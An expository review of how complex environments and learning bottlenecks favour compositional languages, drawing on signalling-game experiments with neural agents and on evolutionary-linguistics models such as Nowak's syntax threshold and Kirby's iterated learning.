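# Environmental complexity and the evolution of human language as a model for emergent communication that generalises

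## Emergent communication and the argument from human language

An emergent language is a signalling system that artificial agents develop themselves because a shared task rewards communication. The agents start with symbols that mean nothing, and any meaning they acquire comes from use. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, trace the method to evolutionary linguistics, where researchers wanted to simulate how human language might have started. For about ten years, others have run the same kind of simulation with deep neural networks, partly in the hope of building machines that can agree on a code for situations their designers did not foresee.

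The codes that agents develop in training often work well in the training situations but badly in new ones. Human languages handle new situations far better. A speaker can describe something that nobody has described before, and a stranger will usually understand. One explanation is that human languages had to serve an open-ended world and each generation learned them from limited examples, so the languages that lasted were built from reusable parts. If so, agents that face similar demands should develop languages that generalise, meaning that communication succeeds beyond the cases they trained on.

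### The signalling game

Most experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees something and sends a message, and a receiver must act correctly using only that message. If the sender may see any of four coloured shapes, either of the two languages below would let the pair play without mistakes.

| What the sender sees | Holistic language | Compositional language |
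|---|---|---|
| red circle | wep | ka-mo |
| red triangle | dof | ka-ti |
| blue triangle | gim | pu-ti |
| blue square | sul | pu-lo |
| blue circle (new) | no word | pu-mo |

In a holistic language, each message stands for a whole meaning and shares no meaningful parts with other messages. In a compositional language, a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

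When a blue circle appears for the first time, the four holistic words don't help. The sender can coin a fifth word, but the receiver can only guess what it means. In the compositional language, the words for both red things begin with *ka*, the words for both blue things begin with *pu* and the words for both triangles end in *ti*, which leaves *mo* for the circle. The sender can say *pu-mo*, and a receiver will understand it on first hearing if it has noticed the same pattern. A receiver that had stored *ka-mo* as one unanalysed chunk would have to guess, as in the holistic language.

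In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether neural agents could communicate about new combinations of familiar attributes. The objects had two to four attributes with between 4 and 100 possible values each, and the researchers kept a tenth of the combinations out of training. For example, the agents might train on blue triangles and red circles and meet a blue circle only in the test.

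### How neural agents learn to play

The sender and the receiver are usually separate neural networks. Their weights start out random, so at first the sender produces arbitrary symbols and the receiver guesses. Occasionally a guess is right, and both agents receive a reward. The training rule makes the choices from a successful round slightly more likely and the choices from a failed round less likely. Over many rounds, some accidental pairings of symbol and meaning become a convention, without anyone telling the sender which symbols to use.

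In most of this work the sender must pick discrete symbols from a fixed list, as a speaker picks words. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that if the sender could transmit continuous numbers, training could use the receiver's error to correct the sender's weights directly, and the two networks would in effect be one large network. Discrete symbols prevent this because a small change in the weights does not gradually turn one symbol into another. The two main solutions are to train the networks from reward alone, using the REINFORCE rule just described, or to replace the hard choice of symbol during training with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax method.

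Two versions of the game differ in the receiver's task. In a referential game, the receiver picks the sender's target from a set that includes distractors. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2017) describes an early referential game between neural networks, in which both agents saw the same two pictures and the receiver had to pick the target. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no set to choose from and must reproduce the attributes of what the sender saw.

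The choice of game affects how much the language has to carry. If the only candidates are a red circle and a blue square, "red" is enough. As *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) points out, a code that is highly ambiguous over all objects can therefore still succeed in nearly every round of a referential game. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, turned this into a theorem. They took a reconstruction game that penalises the squared distance between the receiver's guess and the truth. The receiver's best guess for a message is then the average of all the inputs that share the message, and the best sender is the one that minimises

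Σₘ P(m) · Var[X | m],

where P(m) is how often message m occurs and Var[X | m] is how widely the inputs behind it are spread. Lumping unlike things together raises the sum, so under mild assumptions every optimal code groups similar inputs. No such guarantee holds for the referential game with randomly drawn distractors. There it is enough that a distractor seldom shares the target's message, and an arbitrary sorting of inputs into equally common messages achieves that as well as a sensible one.

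Lazaridou and Baroni describe a version of the picture game in which agents trained on photographs of ordinary objects and then played with blobs of random noise. They communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Their symbols more likely compared some shallow visual property of the two images, such as brightness, and can hardly have meant "dog" or "car". When the game required object properties, success depended on how familiar the objects were. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) tested trained agents on unseen animals and objects, then on a mouse-like animal with wheels, then on things with randomly drawn properties, such as a square, red, furry, metallic object. The agents stayed above chance on unseen objects but did worst on the random ones.

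### Divers and signers

A code that covers only the task at hand may be the right one. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with two sign systems. Scuba divers use a small set of hand signals, each with one precise meaning, because misunderstandings under water are dangerous. American Sign Language is as ambiguous, compositional and open-ended as any spoken language, and its users cooperate in a much wider range of circumstances. Dafoe and colleagues see a trade-off between the one-time effort of building a shared system and the effort of each later use.

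The trade-off fits in one line. Let a narrow code cost F₁ to set up and c₁ per situation to use, on average, and let a general language cost F₂ and c₂. Over n situations the general language is worth having only if

n(c₁ − c₂) > F₂ − F₁.

The right-hand side is large because a full language takes years to learn. On a dive, the left-hand side is zero or negative because one agreed signal is at least as quick as a sentence and safer, so learning a language would not be worthwhile for any number of dives. On land, people keep running into things the divers' signals don't cover. Each one leads to a failure or a laborious mime, which raises c₁ and makes the years of learning begin to look worthwhile.

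Agents in a small signalling game are in the same position as the divers, so it is not very surprising that Dafoe and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2020, wrote that emergent languages "typically do not display the classic hallmarks of human language", naming compositionality and Zipf's law. Zipf's name is given to two patterns. A few words occur very often while most are rare, and common words tend to be short. In one of the studies they drew on, the agents gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs, the reverse of what people do. Lazaridou and Baroni attribute this to the fact that long messages take the agents no extra effort. Long messages are also easier for the receiver to tell apart.

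The remark is now out of date. According to Bailey and colleagues, researchers have since got compositional languages to emerge "numerous times", though usually with much simpler grammars than those of natural languages. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) had agents forage together on a five-by-five grid, each with only part of the information needed to pick the right item. The researchers report five hallmarks of human language, including compositionality and displacement, the ability to refer to what is no longer in view. The claim of compositionality rests on a statistical match between messages and meanings. The unfamiliar item scores in the test were only modestly novel, because they came from the same range as those in training.

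Some of the missing resemblance may also be due to the settings experimenters chose. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) note that only one of eight earlier environments had a vocabulary above 70 symbols, and such small vocabularies limit how long a tail of rare words can be. They searched over game settings for languages that would best prepare a small language model to learn human text, and the best had vocabularies of roughly a thousand to ten thousand symbols. On that test, these languages outperformed all earlier emergent languages and the Hindi sample, which was an outlier, but remained relatively far from the other human languages.

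### The argument in five premises

The historical explanation can now be set out in full. The fifth premise is meant to follow from the other four.

1. Human speakers need to describe more situations than any learner hears described.
2. Learners acquire the language from a limited sample of it.
3. Languages whose patterns extend to new cases therefore survive.
4. Artificial agents usually lack these conditions.
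5. Supplying the conditions should therefore yield protocols that generalise.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. The first two are about human life. Anyone can check them against speakers and children today, but the argument also needs them to have held while language was taking shape. That historical part is the weakest. Chaabouni and colleagues mention, as a conjecture from studies of language origins, that an increasingly complex environment forced language to develop sophisticated generalisation. Four years later, the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) cited them for this as fact. Other proposals are more specific. For example, Bickerton and Szathmáry (2011) argue that the trigger for language was confrontational scavenging, in which early humans drove predators off large carcasses. This is a serious hypothesis, but speech leaves no fossils, and a plausible need for language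 doesn't show that the need shaped its structure.

Premise 3 is essentially mathematical. Given the size of the world and the share of the language that learners hear, we should be able to work out which languages persist. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) summarises the usual reasoning in terms of two competing pressures. A language that only had to be easy to learn would shrink to a single message for everything, while one that only had to distinguish meanings could be entirely holistic. Under both pressures, compositional languages persist because learners can reconstruct them from the part they hear. The limit on how much they hear is called the learning bottleneck. A model can establish this result, but whether actual languages developed this way is again a historical question.

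The fourth and fifth premises are about engineering. The fourth was a fair description of the field in 2022. Galke and colleagues tabulated fifteen experimental set-ups, of which three had new agents learn the language from earlier ones and only one let agents take turns as sender and receiver. Nearly all used a single pair or a small group. Two years earlier, Lazaridou and Baroni had complained that most experimenters tested agents only with their training partners, so a good score might reflect mutual habit more than skill in communicating. Practice has since changed, and the foraging agents of 2025 both send and receive, and play in populations. But Bailey and colleagues find that the field still relies heavily on small models and simple environments.

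Premise 5 is a prediction, and many researchers already act on it. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) observes that agents with ample memory drift towards holistic codes and that the common remedy is a more complex environment. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) cites experiments in which a three-dimensional world, a first-person view and active exploration each improved generalisation. But the prediction is vague about what the agents should generalise to. People cope with new combinations, harder cases, new partners and new tasks, whereas an agent could manage one of these and fail at the rest.

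Premise 5 also does not strictly follow from the first four without the further assumption that artificial learners respond to these conditions as people do. Galke and colleagues doubt this assumption because people and neural networks differ in memory. People fall back on patterns because they cannot remember a separate word for every situation. A large neural network often can, so a limited sample and a big world may not push it to build messages from reusable parts. Galke and colleagues propose giving agents too little capacity to memorise a message for every meaning.

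The results of Chaabouni and colleagues partly support the doubt. When the set of possible inputs was large and varied enough, their agents described new combinations almost perfectly, as premise 5 predicts. But a language's compositionality was virtually unrelated to how well it generalised, and some of the successful languages were so entangled that the researchers struggled to interpret them.

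## What makes an environment complex, and when complexity rewards combining signals

Chaabouni and colleagues' agents handled new combinations well when their inputs were numerous and varied enough. That description conflates at least three properties of an environment, which can have a lot of one and very little of the others.

One property that makes an environment complex is the number of situations worth communicating. The world's rivers have little complexity beyond their number. There are thousands of them, each needs its own name, and the list hardly changes. Situations can also share features that recur in new combinations. A paint shop that sells three colours in three sizes of tin has only nine products, but because every colour comes in every size, three words for colour and three for size describe them all. Finally, people may be unable to predict what they will need to talk about,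 or in what context. Lifeguards on a small beach have only a few unrelated hazards to report in a season, but next year's could include an oil slick or an unexploded mine.

These properties put different demands on a language. Naming thousands of rivers requires many names, but the names don't need meaningful parts. Such parts become possible when the things being named share features. They are useful in an unpredictable environment because speakers who already have them can combine them to describe a new situation, provided that it consists of familiar features.

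### Counting signals

Suppose a group needs to talk about a lion and a monkey, each of which may be running or sleeping. A holistic language needs four signals, one for each event. A compositional language also needs four, two for the animals and two for the actions, so combining signals doesn't reduce the number needed. With ten animals and ten actions, the holistic language needs 100 signals and the compositional language only 20.

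The saving depends on how many of the hundred combinations ever occur. If each animal does only one thing, and no two do the same thing, there are ten events to report. Ten whole signals cover them, while combining still takes twenty parts.

| Objects and actions | Events that occur | Whole signals needed | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
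| 10 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If there are n objects and n actions, and a share p of their combinations occurs as events worth mentioning, a group needs pn² signals to have one for each event, or 2n to have one for each object and action and combine them. Combining therefore takes fewer signals when pn is greater than 2, which means that each object is involved in more than two of these events on average.

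### How errors and learning limit a language

The number of signals a group can usefully have also depends on how well people can hear and learn them. *The Evolution of Language* (Nowak and Krakauer, 1999) models listeners who sometimes mistake one signal for another, more often when the two sound alike. Each added sound therefore makes the others harder to tell apart. *Major Transitions in Language Evolution* (Plotkin and Nowak, 2001) gives a simple case in which the sounds lie along a line of length one and their similarity falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate α. However many sounds the group uses, it can correctly communicate at most 1 + α/2 objects on average. With α = 10, that is six objects. If some objects matter more than others, adding signals can even do harm, because listeners start to confuse the signals for important objects with those for trivial ones.

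Stringing sounds together into words removes this limit, because longer strings allow many more words that listeners can tell apart. But the sounds in a word have no meaning, so this explains why a language has thousands of words but not why its messages have meaningful parts. Nowak and Krakauer suggested that grammar, too, evolved to reduce mistakes. *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models* disputes this kind of explanation with evidence from ape calls, and notes that researchers had almost entirely ignored what happens to a signal between speaker and listener.

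Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, moved the constraint from hearing to learning. In their model, everyone is born knowing no signals, picks them up from other people and dies at a constant rate. Let b be the number of occasions in a lifetime on which a person could learn a signal, q the chance of memorising it on one such occasion, and φ the signal's share of all speech. While a signal is still rare, a person who knows it passes it on to an average of

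R = bqφ

others. Epidemiologists use the same kind of ratio for infections. If R is below one, the people who know the signal die faster than others learn it, and it disappears. If R is above one, it spreads until a share 1 − 1/R of the population knows it.

The rarest of N signals makes up at most 1/N of speech, so a group can keep no more than bq signals, where b is the number of occasions each person has to learn signals and q is the chance of learning on each occasion. With 1,000 occasions and a one-in-ten chance, the limit is 100. Real vocabularies would face a tighter limit because most words are rare. Assuming Zipf's law and the same chance of learning, Plotkin and Nowak calculate that a group needs about 5,000 occasions per person to keep 100 words and about a million to keep 10,000.

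Combining signals helps because people hear the same noun in many different sentences. Each occasion teaches either a noun or a verb, and the chance of memorising it is qₛ, probably a little lower than q because the learner must also remember which kind of word it is. Over b occasions, a group can keep up to bqₛ nouns and verbs in total, which can form up to (bqₛ)²/4 two-word sentences. With 1,000 occasions and a one-in-ten chance of memorising each word, the group can keep up to 100 words and form up to 2,500 sentences, which is more than any learner hears.

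### The threshold for syntax

To compare the two languages, Nowak and colleagues assumed that successful communication improves survival or reproduction. A language's fitness is the sum, over all events, of how often the event happens times the probability that two people both know how to express it. When the signals are well established, the share of people who cannot express a given event is roughly

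pn²/(bq) with whole signals, and

3n/(bqₛ) with a noun and a verb.

The 3 comes from a small piece of bookkeeping. A person who lacks either word cannot produce the sentence, which would give 4n if nobody lacked both. But the youngest people tend to lack both, and counting them once instead of twice brings the figure down to 3n. Syntax gives the higher fitness when fewer people are stuck for a sentence than would be stuck for a whole signal, that is, when

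n > 3q/(p·qₛ).

If parts are as easy to memorise as wholes and every combination occurs, four objects and four actions are enough for natural selection to favour combining signals. With ten of each, more than 30 of the 100 possible combinations must occur, or more than 40 if the chance of memorising a part is a quarter lower than that of memorising a whole. Simply counting signals gives a threshold of 20, because ten signals for objects and ten for actions can describe every combination. In a world with 25 events, combining would therefore save five signals, but natural selection would still favour a whole signal for each event.

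This formula accounts for the number of situations and the sharing of features through n and p, but not for unpredictability, since the events and their rates stay fixed. Plotkin and Nowak remark that syntactic messages can express new ideas and very rare but important events, and the formula for R shows why. People seldom use a whole signal for a rare event, so φ is small and the signal disappears, however much the event matters. They can still say "lion swims" if they often talk about lions and often about swimming, even if nobody has yet seen a lion swim. The threshold leaves out this advantage because it treats all the events that occur as equally frequent, so it probably understates the value of combining signals in an unpredictable world.

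### From an advantage to an origin

Even a correct threshold would only show when combining signals is advantageous. The model compares a population in which everybody uses whole signals with one in which everybody uses nouns and verbs, but the first person to combine signals would have had nobody to talk to who also combined them. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, makes a similar criticism of Nowak and Krakauer, who compared whole words with a simple grammar for two objects and two properties. Both languages were stable once everyone used them, and the evolutionary process in their model did end in grammar. But LaCroix objects that they analysed which system made communication easier, not how the grammatical one could come about.

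Scott-Phillips and Blythe (2013), in *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world*, conclude that the threshold fails when tested against other animals. Non-human primates do not combine their gestures, although they have many more than the threshold requires. Putty-nosed monkeys have fewer signals than it requires, yet they combine two of them. A "pyow" warns of leopards, a "hack" warns of eagles, and a "pyow–hack" seems to announce that the group is about to move.

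Neither case is decisive. "Pyow–hack" has nothing to do with leopards or eagles, and experiments suggest that the monkeys understand it as an idiom, so it isn't syntax in the sense that Nowak and colleagues meant. For the gestures, the threshold depends on how many events are worth communicating and how far they share parts, and neither can be inferred from the number of signals. An ape with 60 gestures for 60 unrelated purposes would gain nothing by combining them. But unless somebody can independently count the relevant events in an ape's life, a supporter of the model can explain away any species that lacks syntax by supposing that p is low.

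The threshold can also be awkwardly low, since sixteen events do not seem many for a social animal. Plotkin and Nowak reply that many species probably understand the world in terms of objects and actions, but have too few events worth telling others about. They presume that changes in social life raised this number among human ancestors, which is plausible, but the model provides no evidence for it. Watumull and Hauser (2014), in *Conceptual and empirical problems with game theoretic approaches to language evolution*, object more broadly that such models assign different fitness values to languages without evidence that their fitness differs.

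Scott-Phillips and Blythe offer another explanation of why combining signals is rare. A signal and the response to it are each useless without the other, so one of them usually has to exist already for another reason. For example, animals probably first urinated at the edge of familiar territory out of fear. Marking the boundary deliberately became useful only after others learned to treat the urine as a sign of where the territory ended. A combined signal can start in a similar way if two existing calls happen to occur together and listeners can learn something from the pair that they cannot learn from either call alone. This coincidence is unusual, and in their model it produces a combined signal only where a separate third call for the same situation would not be stable.

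People can avoid this problem by working out what a speaker intends. Scott-Phillips and Blythe describe Karen, a deaf child with hearing parents and no conventional sign language to learn from. She pointed at a jar of soap bubbles and, without a pause, made the twisting gesture she used for "open". An adult could understand the request at once, although there was no convention for combining the two gestures. If Scott-Phillips and Blythe are right, human ancestors needed this ability before a richer environment could do much to develop their syntax, and an ape without it might never combine its signals, even in an equally rich environment.

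### Selection, mutation or culture

Researchers disagree about whether syntax required special biological changes, and the answer affects how much of syntax an environment could explain. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990) that the human capacity for grammar is an adaptation that evolved gradually because better communication helped people survive and reproduce. The threshold fits most naturally into this account because it gives a condition under which selection could favour a small step towards grammar, although it does not identify the steps.

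In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that syntax arose suddenly, with Merge, an operation that joins two elements into a new unit, which can then be joined to something else. Since one either has this operation or lacks it, they see no room for a halfway syntax. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Berwick and Chomsky co-wrote, argues that Merge explains why language is so recent and has been so stable. On this view, a complex environment at most made Merge useful once it had appeared, and did not build syntax gradually. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea that the mathematics of evolution favours a single mutation.

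A third group of explanations requires no new language faculty. Generally intelligent people could have started combining signals because it works, or because languages change as successive learners acquire them. In *On the Emergence of Compositionality*, De Beule and Bergen simulated small communities whose members described either a whole scene, such as Mary kissing someone, or just a person or an event. The agents reinforced words that had worked and weakened their competitors. Their language became holistic when they described only whole scenes. In the main simulations, a successful compositional language emerged only when whole scenes made up less than about a fifth of the topics. The agents then developed, within one generation, a language that covered all 60 topics with ten words and used word order to mark who did what.

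This result qualifies the idea that shared features reward combining. The scenes always shared people and events, but the agents didn't need a word for Mary unless they sometimes had to talk about Mary alone. The result also depended heavily on how the agents learned. They never broke a whole signal into parts, so they could only build sentences from words they had learned separately. When De Beule and Bergen made the agents ignore scenes until they had mastered single words, a compositional language emerged even though scenes made up half the topics.

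### Whether compositionality is the wrong target

All these accounts try to explain meaningful combination. LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, argues that this is the wrong target for anyone who thinks language evolved gradually. A gradual process should leave precursors, and the only candidates LaCroix found among monkeys and apes were the calls of a few African forest monkeys. Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor already combined signals meaningfully, then nearly all its descendants lost the ability, a few monkeys kept it unchanged for more than 20 million years, and only humans turned it into language, within the past two million years or so. LaCroix finds this history implausible and proposes reflexivity as a better target. Reflexivity is the use of existing communication to shape later communication, as when people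 use the words they have to agree on a new one.

The dilemma overlooks the possibility that compositional signals developed gradually in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, and that monkeys acquired their calls independently. All the intermediate speakers would then be extinct. There is no direct evidence for this history either, but it is just as gradual, and the lack of compositional signals in living apes does not rule it out.

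LaCroix's later paper raises a more damaging objection, that receivers in the standard models don't understand the parts of a signal. Suppose a sender describes a professor's outfit, which may be a dress or a suit and either red or blue. After enough practice, the sender uses one word for the garment and one for the colour, and the receiver always picks the right outfit. Now the sender replaces "red" with "rouge". Someone who understood "dress" would still know that "rouge dress" meant a dress. But the receiver in these models has learned a separate response to each pair of words and has none for this pair, so it can only guess among all four outfits. A complete description carries two bits of information, and the receiver loses both whenever "rouge" appears. That happens half the time, so the average loss is one bit, twice what it would be if the receiver understood the parts.

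The objection also applies to the threshold model. Nowak and colleagues assumed that two people who both know a noun and a verb can communicate with a sentence that combines them, but LaCroix thinks this ability is what needs explaining.

Freeborn (2025) gives the best reply in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, which accepts the criticism of the standard models but shows that a different receiver avoids it. This receiver keeps a record for each word instead of each pair, so a success with "red dress" strengthens its responses to both "red" and "dress". If it simply added the two records together, it would pick the red dress only half the time, and the red suit and the blue dress a quarter of the time each, because each of those matches one of the words. Freeborn therefore adds a rule that exaggerates the lead of the best-supported choice. In simulations, the sender and receiver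 then learned to communicate efficiently, and the receiver lost only about half a bit of information when "red" was replaced.

Freeborn's other receiver learns from both the words and their combinations. It keeps its knowledge of "dress" only if it assumes from the start that an unfamiliar word is independent of the familiar ones. If it treats every message containing the new word as entirely new, it forgets as much as the standard receiver does. Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020), in *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, instead add executive agents that learn to direct the basic senders and receiver when signals are costly. LaCroix accepts that compositional language can evolve this way but attributes this to the executives' reflexivity.

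Freeborn's results make compositionality a viable target again, but they come from changing the learner, while the professor owns the same four outfits throughout. A receiver that records only whole messages would still treat each message as a separate item if the professor owned four thousand outfits.

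## How learning from few examples favours languages that generalise

A receiver that memorises only whole messages can do well if it hears all of them. With four thousand outfits, it probably won't hear them all, and anyone who later learns the code from it will also miss those messages. The same problem arises in every generation of human language users, because children learn from people who also heard only a sample.

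In what linguists call iterated learning, each learner learns a behaviour from the output of someone who learned it the same way. In the late 1990s, a group at the University of Edinburgh began to simulate this process with artificial agents. The agents' languages started as random strings and developed grammar, although the agents did not evolve and nobody rewarded them for communicating well.

### One generation of the model

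The simplest version has one teacher and one learner, and each generation goes through four steps.

1. The computer picks a sample of meanings at random, for example 50 out of several hundred.
2. The teacher produces a signal for each meaning in the sample. If its language doesn't cover a meaning, it invents a signal.
3. The learner sees each meaning together with its signal and looks for patterns, which determine what it would say for the other meanings.
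4. The learner replaces the teacher, and a new learner arrives that knows no language.

All learners start out identical, so the examples are the only thing that passes from one generation to the next. If a learner neither hears a signal in the sample nor can work it out from the other examples, the signal disappears. Because of this learning bottleneck, after many generations the language consists mostly of signals that learners are likely to hear or can work out.

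### From random strings to grammar

In *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity*, Kirby had the agents use letters of the alphabet to describe simple events, such as Mary loving John. The first speaker invented a random string of one to three letters for each event. The learner stored every string as a separate rule and then looked for pairs of rules it could replace with a more general one.

Kirby illustrates this with English words. A learner that hears "heatherlovesjohn" and "heatherlovespeter" can split off the part they share, which leaves "john" and "peter" as words for the two men. After also hearing "marylovesjohn" and "marylovesheather", it has a rule that allows any of the four names on either side of "loves", so it can produce sixteen sentences from the four it has heard.

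Random strings rarely give a learner anything to generalise from, but occasionally two strings for similar events share a letter by accident. One early speaker had 43 rules, most of which paired a single event with an arbitrary string, and could describe very little of its world. By the end of a simulation with five actions and five participants, one sentence rule and ten words covered every event. With the same 50 examples per generation, languages in larger worlds took longer to reach this point.

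In another version, the agents also had to describe what people said or believed, as in "Peter says that Mary loves John". After 100 generations, their grammar for simple events had separate words for the same person as subject and as object, rather like Latin cases. Most of the longer messages were still unanalysed strings. After 1,000 generations, each person had a single name, and a new rule placed one sentence inside another. The agents had never heard more than two levels of embedding, but this rule let them describe any number of levels.

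Hurford (2000) argues in *Social Transmission Favours Linguistic Generalization* that general rules spread because they produce more of the speech that others learn from, even if no learner favours them for being general. For example, a child who hears the same word for 3, 5 and 7 could take it to mean "odd number" or "prime number", and may have no preference. But a child who settles on "odd" will grow up to use the word for 9 and 15 too, and so will give the next generation more examples to learn from.

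In Hurford's simulation, four adults and a child talked about a small cast of people and pets. After two rounds of learning and replacement, a typical speaker had 107 separate entries. After thirty rounds, three word-order rules and sixteen words were enough. The language became regular even when learners generalised only a quarter of the time and otherwise memorised what they heard. Some of these learners formed no general rules, but the sentences they had memorised still followed the community's rules, so a language can be regular even if some of its speakers don't know its rules.

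Common expressions could escape this process. An event always kept its own unanalysable word if it made up at least 8 per cent of what the agents talked about, and never did if it made up 2 per cent or less. Learners encountered the very common word early and often, so it survived even though no rule produced it.

### How much of a language gets through

Brighton (2002), in *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission*, used a mathematical model to work out when scarce examples favour compositional languages. Suppose that things have F features, such as size, colour and shape, and that each feature can take V values, so there are V^F possible meanings. The calculation is short if these meanings all occur equally often. The learner hears R examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed.

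Consider the signal for a small blue circle. In a holistic language, the learner can reproduce it only after hearing that exact signal. Each example has a 1 in V^F chance of being the right one, so all R examples miss it with probability (1 − 1/V^F)^R. The signal therefore survives with probability

1 − (1 − 1/V^F)^R.

In a compositional language, the learner needs to have heard "small", "blue" and "circle", but not necessarily together. An example contains "blue" with probability 1/V, so the learner hears "blue" at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/V)^R. The same is true of the other parts, and the whole signal survives with probability

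(1 − (1 − 1/V)^R)^F.

| Features | Values of each | Possible meanings | Examples heard | Holistic signal survives | Compositional signal survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 25 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 25 | 18% | 99% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 25 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When there is only one feature, the two formulas are the same. A list of 125 unrelated things, like the names of rivers, gives the learner nothing to recombine. If the 125 meanings are instead combinations of three features with five values each, 25 examples are almost always enough to learn a compositional language, although the learner hears at most a fifth of the possible signals.

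Going from three features to five, with five values each, makes the world 25 times larger. This makes a holistic language much harder to learn but hardly affects a compositional one, which needs only ten more words. Keeping three features but giving each ten values creates a smaller world than adding two features does, yet it makes the compositional language harder to learn, because 25 examples often fail to include all ten colours. The way the world grows therefore matters as well as its size, because a compositional language can reuse old words in new combinations when features are added but needs new words when values are added.

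With 1,000 examples, nearly every signal is passed on and the compositional language has no advantage. How tight the bottleneck is depends on how complex the world is. With three features of five values each, a learner needs 19 examples of a compositional language to keep a signal with 95 per cent probability, and 373 of a holistic one. With five features, the numbers rise to 21 and about 9,400.

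If 18 per cent of holistic signals survive each generation, only about 3 per cent of the originals are left after two generations. The compositional language in the same world loses one of its fifteen words roughly every eighteen generations. If a speaker coins a replacement for that word alone, the vocabulary changes slowly while the structure persists.

In *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*, Kirby compared a holistic language with a compositional one, using 100 objects and 50 examples per generation. The holistic language could describe 45 per cent of the objects after one generation, 22 per cent after two and none after eight. The compositional language could still describe all 100.

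Comparing two pure languages doesn't show how one could turn into the other, so Kirby also started simulations from mixtures, in which agents could describe some objects with whole signals and others by combining parts. If agents never invented expressions, every mixture eventually died out, because nobody could replace a lost one. When agents who lacked an expression invented one a tenth of the time, every mixture moved towards the fully compositional language.

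### The structure of the world

The formulas assume that every combination occurs. In *Iterated Learning*, Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003) describe a more general version, in which a fixed number of objects are scattered at random among the possible combinations. Compositional languages again have the greatest advantage when learners see few of the objects and can distinguish a fair number of features and values. But the advantage shrinks if the agents make too many distinctions, because the objects then have little in common and hearing about some of them teaches a learner little about the rest. Nowak and colleagues' threshold gave a similar result, since combining signals had no advantage if too few combinations occurred.

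Smith and colleagues then tested whether a compositional language would develop from a random one. Their agents were simple neural networks that could associate signals, or parts of signals, with whole meanings or single features. Each object had three features, each with five possible values. In some environments the researchers chose objects that shared as many feature values as possible, and in others they chose objects at random. They measured compositionality as the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among signals, now known as topographic similarity.

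When learners heard the complete language, most of the 1,000 runs ended with a holistic one. Highly compositional languages were rare and appeared only where the objects overlapped. When learners saw only 40 per cent of the objects, highly compositional languages became common, especially where the objects overlapped. The published runs without a bottleneck also had fewer objects, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Still, the difference matches the mathematical prediction. A learner that hears everything can copy a holistic language, so there is no pressure for the language to change.

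This result bears on an old argument by Noam Chomsky and others that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language, so much of it must be innate. Smith and colleagues reply that the shortage of examples gives languages their structure, and that children can learn from so few because languages that took more examples to learn have disappeared. They acknowledge that a biological explanation is still needed for the learner's ability to find that structure.

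### What the learner has to bring

In the mathematical model, learners need to hear a word only once to know which part of the signal goes with which part of the meaning. Brighton calls this optimal generalisation. Kirby points out that realistic learners would need more examples and would sometimes divide a signal in the wrong place.

The learner can do this only if it already perceives the world in terms of the right features. A child who saw a blue circle as an indivisible whole could not attach a word to its colour. In most of the simulations, teacher and learner share a predefined set of features, and the learner observes the intended meaning along with each signal. Smith and colleagues call this an obvious oversimplification.

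Kirby relaxed the assumption a little by offering agents eight ways of describing the same objects, from a single feature with 256 values to eight features with two values each. Different communities settled on different systems, and some used several at once. On average, the system with eight two-valued features did best. Kirby admits the model can't explain why no natural language divides everything into pairs. The model ignores the length of signals, and such a language would need very long sentences. The experimenter also still has to supply the set of features that agents choose from.

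#### A preference for short descriptions

The learner must also prefer to reuse parts when it could just memorise. Brighton, in *Compositionality, Linguistic Evolution, and Induction by Minimum Description Length*, derives this preference from a general principle for choosing among explanations of data. The learner picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number it takes to write down the data D with the hypothesis's help. A complete list of everything the learner has heard fits the data perfectly but is long. A rule that allowed any signal for any meaning would be very short, but the learner would then need many bits to record which signal the teacher actually used. The best hypothesis is a compromise between the two.

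In Brighton's example, meanings have three features with two values each, and the learner hears *adf*, *ace*, *bdf*, *bce*, *ade* and *acf* for six of the eight possible meanings. Each letter depends only on the feature in the same position, so storing what the six letters mean gives a shorter description than storing six separate signals. The shorter description also yields *bcf* and *bde*, which the learner has never heard. If the six signals had been random strings, the shortest description would have been a list of them, and the learner could have expressed only those six meanings.

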